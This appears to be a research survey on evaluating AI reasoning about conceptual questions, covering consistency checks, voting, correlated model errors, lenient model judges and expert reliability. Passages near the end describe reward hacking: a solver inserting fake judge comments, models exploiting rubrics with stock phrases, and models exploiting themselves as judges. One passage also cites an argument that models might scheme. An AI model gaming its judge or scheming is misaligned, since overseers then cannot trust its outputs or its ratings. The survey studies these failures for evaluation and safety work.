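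Checking constraints by hand matters because a faulty one can make sound answers look contradictory. Conceptual claims are often vague, so two instances may also interpret the same words differently. One might take "people have free will" to mean that people act on their own desires, while another takes it to mean that they could have done otherwise. Their probabilities could then conflict even if each instance judged its own interpretation well.

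Cooper and colleagues think that inconsistency on a set of questions is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. That seems right, but high consistency doesn't justify trust in the same way. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) ran into this problem with contested values in *VAL-Bench*, a test with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies described in Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A model judge scores how far the two replies agree.

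Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 out of 100 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. The low score may come from defending whichever side the prompt assigns rather than from confused beliefs. The high scores are also hard to interpret. Refusing both prompts earns full marks and refusing one earns half, so Claude Haiku 3.5 got about 30 of its 69 points from refusals, though it did about as well on the pairs where it answered both prompts. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could score highly while holding values that many people reject.

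### Where the conflicts come from

A model may contradict itself because the people who wrote its training text contradicted each other. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case in which half of the text comes from a writer who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Suppose the first writer produced 80 per cent of the formal text and the second produced 80 per cent of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a user asks formally and 0.2 when the user asks informally. The answer therefore depends on the user's style, which is no evidence about the claim. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it as well as possible. Philosophy may be especially prone to this problem, since opposing schools often have their own vocabularies.

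Larger models are sometimes less consistent than smaller ones. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Under one of its rules, a model that accepts "dog" as a continuation of "A golden retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 270 million parameters, satisfied rules of this kind better than chance in 80 per cent of cases. The largest, with 12 billion, did so in 45 per cent. Consistency also fell with size in the Llama and Qwen families. Size made little difference on rules about negation, and the larger Qwen models were somewhat better at recognising that nothing is both a mammal and a reptile.

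The decline occurred because larger models increasingly favoured the specific word over the general one. This may reflect good prediction rather than bad logic, since people usually call a golden retriever a dog. Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for the number of plausible continuations, but still warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The experiment also provides little evidence about assistants that reason at length before answering.

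### Making forecasts consistent

The simplest way to remove a conflict is to replace the answers with the nearest consistent numbers, a method called *projection*. In the opening example, projection replaces both 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.35.

Researchers can test whether this helps by using forecasts, whose outcomes eventually become known. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Dragonevskiy extends an older theorem that projection improves the total score across the related questions whatever happens. But the improvement can be tiny. If A turns out false, the squared errors in the example fall only from 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245, and the forecast for A by itself gets worse.

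Yuan, Alur and colleagues compared projection with several alternatives in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). GPT-5.1, with web search, first forecast answers to questions from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, another model wrote related questions about events such as the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, or a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5 per cent has also won by at least 1 per cent. GPT-5.1 forecast the related questions separately, and its answers often conflicted.

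| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that alternatives sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model with no special training reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combining ten separate forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| A trained model reconsiders the related forecasts together | −9.3% | −86% |

Projection made the forecasts perfectly consistent but barely improved their accuracy. The untrained model also made them perfectly consistent, but *less* accurate. The best method used a second model, which read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group of questions before revising the forecasts. Its gain fell to 2.7 per cent when Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, presumably because the numbers alone don't indicate which forecast has better support.

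This is encouraging for people who want to use contradictions to improve a model's reasoning, but Yuan and colleagues had trained the second model on past questions with known outcomes, rewarding accuracy as well as consistency. Philosophy has no such outcomes, so a model developed for it would be closer to the untrained model.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 is consistent even if the claim is false. A model that answers 0.5 to both is also consistent, but its answers are uninformative. Dragonevskiy found that penalising a model during training for every profitable bet against it cut the profits available from negated claims about a hundredfold, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers of this kind. Adding a reward for calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to how often claims are true, prevented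 the collapse without reducing accuracy. This reward again requires some claims with known answers. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent after training, but it was also almost completely confident on most questions, and the training did not correct false factual claims.

Training for consistency can also make the remaining errors harder to find. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the example of a model judging two opposite claims, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If the model accepts both, anyone can see that it is wrong about one of them without doing the arithmetic. If it accepts only the second, it is still wrong, but it has accepted one claim and rejected the other, just as a correct model would. Gorbett and colleagues call this mistake a *flip*. A system trained to answer opposite claims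 consistently will rarely accept both, so nearly all its remaining errors will be flips. Contradictions are therefore most useful as evidence about models that developers have not trained to avoid them.

A contradiction also doesn't show which claim is wrong, but asking more questions can help narrow it down. Suppose the researcher in the opening example also gets 0.1 for "A without B" and 0.5 for "A is false". Changing the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.5 would make all four answers consistent, while keeping it at 0.3 would require changing at least two others. The 0.3 is probably wrong, although the other three answers could share a mistake.

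How well a belief fits with a model's other beliefs may help researchers choose which beliefs to check. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the activations of 12 models to estimate this fit for each factual belief, then challenged the models in conversation. Beliefs that fitted poorly moved more in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, even compared with beliefs that the model held equally strongly. The study measured how far beliefs moved, which doesn't show whether they were false, because true beliefs can move too.

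### Taking a vote

A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times, or ask several models, and take the most common answer. The case for *majority voting* goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each of three voters has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 90 per cent. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter.

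The theorem also implies that voting makes errors more likely when most samples are wrong. If a model gives the wrong answer in 60 per cent of its samples, a vote over nine samples will be wrong 73 per cent of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98 per cent. On a conceptual question, nobody can tell whether repeated sampling is removing an occasional slip or reinforcing a mistake the model usually makes.

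Voting also requires answers that someone can sort and count. Two essays may reach the same verdict through incompatible arguments, and counting the verdicts doesn't test whether either argument works. LMCA's raters gave no credit to the claim that most philosophers hold a view, and it's hard to see why agreement among language models should get more.

### How often models make the same mistake

Comparing answers from different models should help catch errors if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options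 per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

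If two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree by chance on 52 per cent of questions, because both will be right 49 per cent of the time and both will pick the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

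Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Tempting wrong options probably account for others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which GPT-4.1 and a Claude Sonnet model both missed 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14, and both gave these shared wrong answers with high confidence.

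Models' errors are also correlated on questions that don't provide answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

### What a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people, and the questions included many on which people disagreed. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

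*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but the panel was right only 72 per cent of the time. It was more reliable when unanimous: all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 91 per cent of those.

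Here "right" means agreeing with most people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings. Models also share errors where the answers are more settled. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

| Test | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement follows from another (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
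| The same task with different texts (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons with the best model are a little unfair to voting, because identifying that model requires an answer key. On the first test, the average judge was right about 67.5 per cent of the time, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random. A random judge is perhaps the relevant comparison on a conceptual question, where nobody knows which model is best.

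Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 open-ended maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17. On graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7 per cent when Chen asked for written answers instead of multiple choice. Multiple-choice tests probably hide some shared failures, because in a large group at least one model is likely to guess right.

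Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models could each be wrong on half of the questions, with the first two making independent errors. If the third is wrong only when exactly one of the others is, all three never fail together. If it is wrong only when both or neither of the others is, all three fail on a quarter of the questions. The errors of every pair are uncorrelated in both cases, so researchers would have to check all three models' answers together against an answer key to tell the cases apart.

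### Different developers, similar blind spots

People often try to get independent opinions by using models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues measured how much this helps when two models check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

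Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

The experiments, on 15 open-weight models, gave similar results. With one type of probe reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. A more accurate checker therefore seems more valuable than a merely different one, but accuracy is harder to establish than difference without an answer key.

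Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues count such cases to set a minimum for the rate of shared error. On three datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models accepted in their outputs were false, but the method established a minimum of only 2 to 11 per cent. Much of the difference came from shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so neither contradicts itself.

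### An alarm for judges

Disagreement between models can also prove that some of them are unreliable. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), the user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program searches for an answer key under which they would all meet it. If none exists, it raises an alarm.

Suppose two judges mark ten answers as right or wrong and disagree about six. One of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so they made at least six mistakes between them. If both were at least 80 per cent accurate on these answers, they would have made at most four. At least one judge was therefore less than 80 per cent accurate, whatever the correct answers are.

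The logic is sound, but the paper's demonstration appears to contain an error. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking each as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would make both graders more than 50 per cent accurate on each of the three verdicts. A key with 4 wins for the first answer, 16 for the second and 5 ties would allow this. Given the verdicts they recorded, one grader could have been right on 3, 10 and 5 of these respectively, and the other on 4, 16 and 3.

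An alarm doesn't identify the bad judge, and judges who all make the same mistake will never set it off. The method also assumes that the questions have right answers. Two careful judges might disagree on contested moral questions often enough to raise the alarm because those questions have no single correct verdict, and the program can't distinguish that case from bad judging.

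## Model judges and training on their verdicts

Critics and debates produce objections, and someone has to decide which ones are good. Experts are too slow to rate them all, so developers usually have a model judge do it. They can also use the judge's ratings as the reward for training other models, which will then learn to produce whatever the judge tends to rate highly.

### How close the best judges come to the experts

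In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models on LMCA, their collection of expert-rated critiques. GPT-5 did best, with less than half the ranking error of random ratings, and the two weakest models did no better than random. Models with greater general ability mostly judged better, and newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. The researchers had worried that stronger models might be worse judges, because companies also train them to please users and may make them reluctant to question accepted ideas.

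Those results are now history. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a weighted average of three tests:

- LMCA counts for 60 per cent.
- ACCoRD, the consistency test, counts for 20 per cent.
- DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, counts for 20 per cent. The questions concern agents whose choices someone can predict, or who are dealing with near copies of themselves.

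The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 (95 per cent confidence interval ± 2.1). Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 91 because they expect even an ideal judge to score about 85 on LMCA (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. If that continues, the researchers loosely expect LMCA scores to start nearing their limit in about the second half of 2027.

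The index measures more than judging. DTBench has an answer key, and Claude Fable 5 already answers 98 per cent of its questions correctly. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since perfect marks on the other two tests would supply only 40 of its 73.6 points. General ability also doesn't fully predict the ranking, since Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but ranked below Opus 5 on this index.

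The LMCA score can't detect a judge that is too generous by the same amount on every critique. The score is a correlation, as Epoch AI explains, so a judge could add 0.3 to every rating and still get a perfect score. The older ranking error can't detect this either. When Cooper and colleagues used squared error, which does penalise generosity, only a few frontier models of 2025 did better than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

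### Whether reasoning makes a better judge

In 2025, letting a model judge think for longer did not clearly reduce its errors. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each with and without extended thinking, the long private reasoning that developers train with reinforcement learning. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, for instance, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guessed that developers had trained extended thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

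The results of a later, small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* look more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.8's error fell 23 per cent, from 0.065 when it gave only a number to 0.050 when it reasoned in writing first. For the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

This result is compatible with the 2025 finding because the two experiments compared different things. The 2025 models wrote out an analysis of the critique even with extended thinking switched off, so that experiment measured the value of *additional* reasoning, while the later test compared some reasoning with none. The two Opus 4.8 conditions also differed in other ways, since the number-only rating was an average of eight samples on a scale from 0 to 99. Written reasoning probably helps a strong judge, but nobody has shown that longer reasoning helps much more.

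### Judges that approve too much

In the Counterexample Game, Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the philosophers did. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in twelve models that judged whether the experiments proposed in machine-learning research plans could properly test the hypothesis. A plan might fail, for example, because it compares a new method with the wrong alternatives or because test data leaks into the training data.

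The researchers started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness, and discarded those with middling scores. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results, and a second model checked the extracts against the originals. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

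Each model judged the proposals twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict prompt that told it to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Judge | Flawed plans approved, neutral prompt | Sound plans approved, neutral prompt | Flawed plans approved, strict prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
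| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the neutral prompt, the average model would be nearly useless as a filter. It would approve about 46 of 50 sound plans and 37 of 50 flawed ones, so filtering would reduce the share of flawed plans only from 50 to 45 per cent.

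The strict prompt made the models harsher but, on average, no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and flawed plans was 17.8 percentage points with the neutral prompt and 16.3 with the strict one. The effect varied widely between models. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 grew from 25 to 39 points, while GPT-5.4, the best judge under the neutral prompt, rejected every plan under the strict one. Picking the right prompt for each model would require plans that people had already labelled, which aren't available when there is no ground truth.

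The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so their soundness scores may reflect results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same information the models had, with one researcher per plan. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the plans that these researchers considered unsound.

The experts were harsher than the reviewers. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers' labels on 260 of the 327 plans, and rejected 50 of the 119 that reviewers had rated highly. The experts approved 26 per cent of the plans overall, while the average model approved about 72 per cent with the neutral prompt. One expert's verdict on a plan is noisy, and the study doesn't measure how often two experts would agree, but that noise can't easily explain such a large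 difference in one direction.

Several other explanations also fail. The bias was about the same on papers from 2026, which some of the models could not have seen in training, and hiding the names of methods changed the results by roughly one percentage point. A system that looked up related research before judging still approved 65.7 per cent of the flawed plans at its strictest setting. Approval of flawed plans rose from 69 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 81 per cent with the 35-billion-parameter version. A version of the larger model that had not been trained as an assistant behaved much like the one that had, which counts against the theory that models approve bad plans simply because companies train them to be agreeable.

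The models' verdicts do depend on the content of the plans. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments had little to do with the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. Judges seem to catch gross errors but miss subtle ones, the ones people most need help with.

### Style, prestige and taking sides

Leniency is harder to correct when it varies from text to text. The Qwen model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* overrated worthless critiques much more when a model had written them, perhaps because model-written prose is fluent and confident.

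Model judges may favour their own writing. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models preferred their own writing to that of other models. The paper's own experiment doesn't test this. In it, a judge declared about as many ties whichever models had debated, but a count of ties can't show which model the judge favours when it does pick a winner.

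What Radharapu and colleagues did test was how models behave on questions that divide people. They assembled about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems, political controversies and matters of taste. For some of the sources they had records of how people answered, and kept only questions on which no answer had more than about 70 per cent support. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, then took three roles:

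1. As respondents, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
2. As judges, they read a short case for each side and could prefer one or declare a tie. In another version, they gave each case a separate score out of ten.
3. As judges of a debate, they read three rounds of argument before deciding.

The models were fairly neutral when they answered for themselves, particularly on controversial questions, but much less neutral when they judged two cases side by side. They tended to choose the option that saved more lives in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. Debate also made them less neutral on most types of questions.

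This doesn't prove that the judges were partisan, since one case may have been better argued than the other. The researchers found that the quality of reasoning and presentation affected the judges' scores, which were often equal when both cases were well put. When they replaced the cases with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave both very low scores. A better test would use cases that experts had rated as equally good, much as *MOREBENCH* did for its checklists. Still, a developer who sees a chatbot answer "this is debatable" can't assume that the same model will be even-handed when it marks other models' answers.

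A judge that always declares a tie is wrong when one side of a dispute has much better arguments, and its verdicts are no help in training. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a model should sometimes take a stand on a question that divides people.

Models that review academic papers have shown a cruder bias, towards prestigious authors. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) summarises an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which four models reviewed economics papers. The models' ratings broadly matched the rankings of the journals that had published the papers. But when the experimenters changed the names and institutions on a paper, the models favoured elite universities, and famous men over famous women. A judge that relies on prestige may look accurate while taking little account of the argument, because prestigious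 authors do publish in better journals. Reinstein and colleagues designed a more demanding comparison, in which GPT-5 Pro rates 59 social science papers on the same criteria as paid expert reviewers. They planned to follow it with papers whose human reviews were not yet public, so the model could not have memorised them.

A judge can have any of these biases and still give consistent verdicts. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models choose the better of two arguments in nearly 14,000 pairs, and asked each model three times. At most 7.75 per cent of the verdicts changed between runs. Agreement with human choices was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for the best model, and the smaller models were more stable than the larger ones but less accurate. Each human choice came from a single crowd worker,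 so the highest achievable agreement is unknown. Even so, the results show that one can learn very little about whether a judge is right by repeating the question.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

If judges have systematic faults, developers can try to train the faults away. The researchers behind *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with a few hundred of LMCA's expert ratings. They couldn't train the model to imitate the experts' reasoning, because the experts had mostly recorded numbers with few comments. They therefore trained it to produce a rating immediately:

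1. The model reads a position, a critique and the rating instructions, and must reply with a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. Before it writes anything, it assigns a probability to each digit. The researchers use the average digit, weighted by these probabilities, as its rating. If it gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the rating is 7.4. This requires only one pass through the model and gives the same result every time.
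3. Training pushes the ten probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.

Calling the expert's rating *m* on the digit scale, a bell curve (or Gaussian) sets the target for each digit *d* in proportion to

exp(−(*d* − *m*)² / 2σ²)

where σ controls the width. With *m* = 5 and σ = 1, for example, the target is about 40 per cent for the digit 5, 24 per cent each for 4 and 6, and 5 per cent each for 3 and 7. The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*(*d*) log *p*(*d*), where *q* is the target and *p* is the model's own probability. It is lowest when the two match.

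The bell curve allows for noise in expert ratings because it penalises a near miss much less than a distant one. It also prevents the model from matching a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest, which would mean that the critique is either worthless or perfect. The simpler method of penalising the distance between the model's average digit and the expert's rating would allow this.

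The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen 3.6-27B on each training set. All five copies did better than the original on critiques they hadn't seen. They closed about half the gap between the original and Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing and averaging three attempts.

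Most of the improvement was in how the model scored bad critiques. In one test set, the original model gave worthless model-written critiques an average score of 0.72 and scored 29 per cent of them at least 0.9, while the trained model scored none of them that high.

The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, which suggests that it had not simply learned to mark down anything that sounds like a chatbot. The stability of its ratings under rewording is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the untrained model's ratings were almost as stable and far less accurate.

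Translation into Mandarin had given mixed results, and one follow-up experiment suggests that the researchers had stopped training too early. They repeated one of the five divisions with twelve passes through the training data instead of three, and with fewer critiques (262 instead of 343):

| Ranking error on unseen critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
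| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

If this holds up on the other four divisions, a fairly small model can halve its error with a few hundred ratings. The researchers conclude that models already have much of the ability to evaluate arguments and that ordinary prompts don't bring it out. That seems plausible, because a model can't learn much philosophy from 262 ratings. But it could learn Cooper's standards from them, since Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, and the experiment can't easily show whether the model became better at evaluating arguments or only at predicting Cooper's ratings.

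Another way to adapt a judge takes fewer resources. Cooper and colleagues show a model the rating instructions and three critiques of a position with experts' ratings, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same position. They report fairly accurate results. Experts must first rate several critiques of each position, which is practical for a benchmark but hardly practical for training on thousands of new questions.

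### When the judge sets the reward

The researchers who trained the Qwen judge want to train a model to write critiques, using the judge's rating as the reward. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, because there are probably many ways to get a high rating without reasoning well.

DeepSeek's training method raises or lowers the probability of a model's output according to how its reward compares with the average of its group. A judge that is equally generous to every output therefore does no damage, since ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have the same effect as ratings of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the judge is so generous that every output gets the same rating, however, the model learns nothing. A judge that adds 0.3 only to fluent critiques is much more harmful, because it raises their ratings relative to the rest of the group, and training then makes fluency more common whether or not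 the reasoning improves.

A judge's good benchmark score gives limited protection against overrated critiques. Suppose a judge's rating equals a critique's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If ratings and quality have a correlation of *r*, then on average only *r*² of a critique's apparent advantage is real. With *r* = 0.7, a critique rated 0.4 above average is, on average, only about 0.2 better than average. This shortfall is tolerable because higher ratings still go with better critiques.

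Real errors are less regular. If one critique in 1,000 contained a phrase that made the judge award full marks, the phrase would turn up once or twice in a test set the size of LMCA and hardly affect the correlation. But a developer who generated 5,000 critiques and kept the highest-rated one would have a 99 per cent chance of generating at least one with such a phrase. Reinforcement learning also searches for highly rated outputs, and it makes the ones it finds more common. The rewording test doesn't rule out such phrases, because whoever reworded the critiques wasn't trying to raise their ratings.

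Kenton and colleagues saw something like this in mathematics, where their solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and they could tell that its accuracy was falling only by using an answer key. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the pattern more widely in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They report that models trained on their own ratings learn to exploit themselves as judges, and that training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked and degrades where they cannot. They also rank training signals, from proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom, and find that the demonstrated improvements are stronger for signals higher in the ranking. Most of the papers were only months old, so these findings are not settled.

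Improving models' conceptual reasoning might make them more likely to *scheme*, or covertly work towards goals their developers don't share. In the LessWrong post *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. Supporters of improving conceptual reasoning accept that it could speed up scheming, but expect it to speed up safety research more. Neither side can settle this disagreement by experiment yet, so it is itself a conceptual question.

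### Rewards from written criteria

Developers can make a judge's task easier by giving it a list of criteria, often called a *rubric*, and rewarding the model for each one it meets. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple version of the reward is:

Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights penalise faults. Narrow criteria are attractive because people, and probably models, agree more readily about whether a response meets one of them than about how good it is overall, as the experts who marked responses for *MOREBENCH* did.

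The trouble is that a response can often meet a criterion without doing what its author had in mind. Take the argument that a system must be honest because it gave truthful answers on tests, and suppose that the rubric for assessing it awards:

- 3 points for discussing the limits of the tests;
- 2 points for considering an explanation other than honesty;
- 1 point for stating a level of confidence.

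A model could write, "The tests did not cover every situation, and one might worry that the system merely learned to please its graders. Taken as a whole, however, the evidence is reassuring, and we can be fairly confident that the system is honest." A judge that applied the scoring criteria literally would award all six points, even though the passage still makes the bad inference and now gives the reader the impression that the objections have been dealt with.

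A stricter criterion might require the response to explain *why* the test results favour honesty over the alternative. Stock phrases won't satisfy that, but the judge has to decide whether the explanation works, which is the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to avoid. The same problem applies to almost any criterion for a philosophical argument. A model can probably satisfy mechanically any criterion that a judge can check mechanically. Criteria that capture what matters require judgement, so the judge's usual leniency and preference for fluent prose can affect the grade again.

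Rubrics also tend to reward length. Developers can subtract points for padding or add a negative criterion for each new trick, but only after someone notices it. If the judge's rating is the only measure of progress, developers can't distinguish a model that has learned to exploit the rubric from one that has learned to reason.

As an outside check, experts could rate a sample of the model's critiques at intervals during training, without knowing which stage each critique came from or how the judge had rated it. If the judge's ratings kept rising after the experts' ratings had stopped, the developers would know that the model was exploiting the judge, and roughly when it had started. Rating 200 critiques at 5 to 15 minutes each would take one expert 17 to 50 hours. The check would miss any trick that also fooled the experts.

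## What human reviewers catch and miss

Developers train and test model judges on experts' ratings, so the experts' mistakes matter. Experts can be very accurate. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how they knew. But experts can also be confident and wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how each would perform. He remained just as convinced after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

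Kahneman and Klein describe both cases in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Gary Klein had spent much of a career studying experts like the nurses, while Kahneman had mostly studied people's mistakes. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they largely agreed on two conditions:

- The situation must contain reliable cues to what is going on.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

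On one view, skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. An experienced fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse by recognizing similarities to earlier fires. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise develops only under particular conditions. Long-range political forecasting does not meet one of those conditions. In Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because history is too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead.

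People can also be expert in one part of a job and not in another. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise among accountants, livestock judges and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at assessing unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

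### Feedback in philosophy

Conceptual questions probably meet the first condition in part, since bad arguments have features in common. The second condition is the bigger problem, because a reviewer who accepts a bad argument about free will may never learn of the mistake, whereas a nurse who suspects an infection soon sees the test results.

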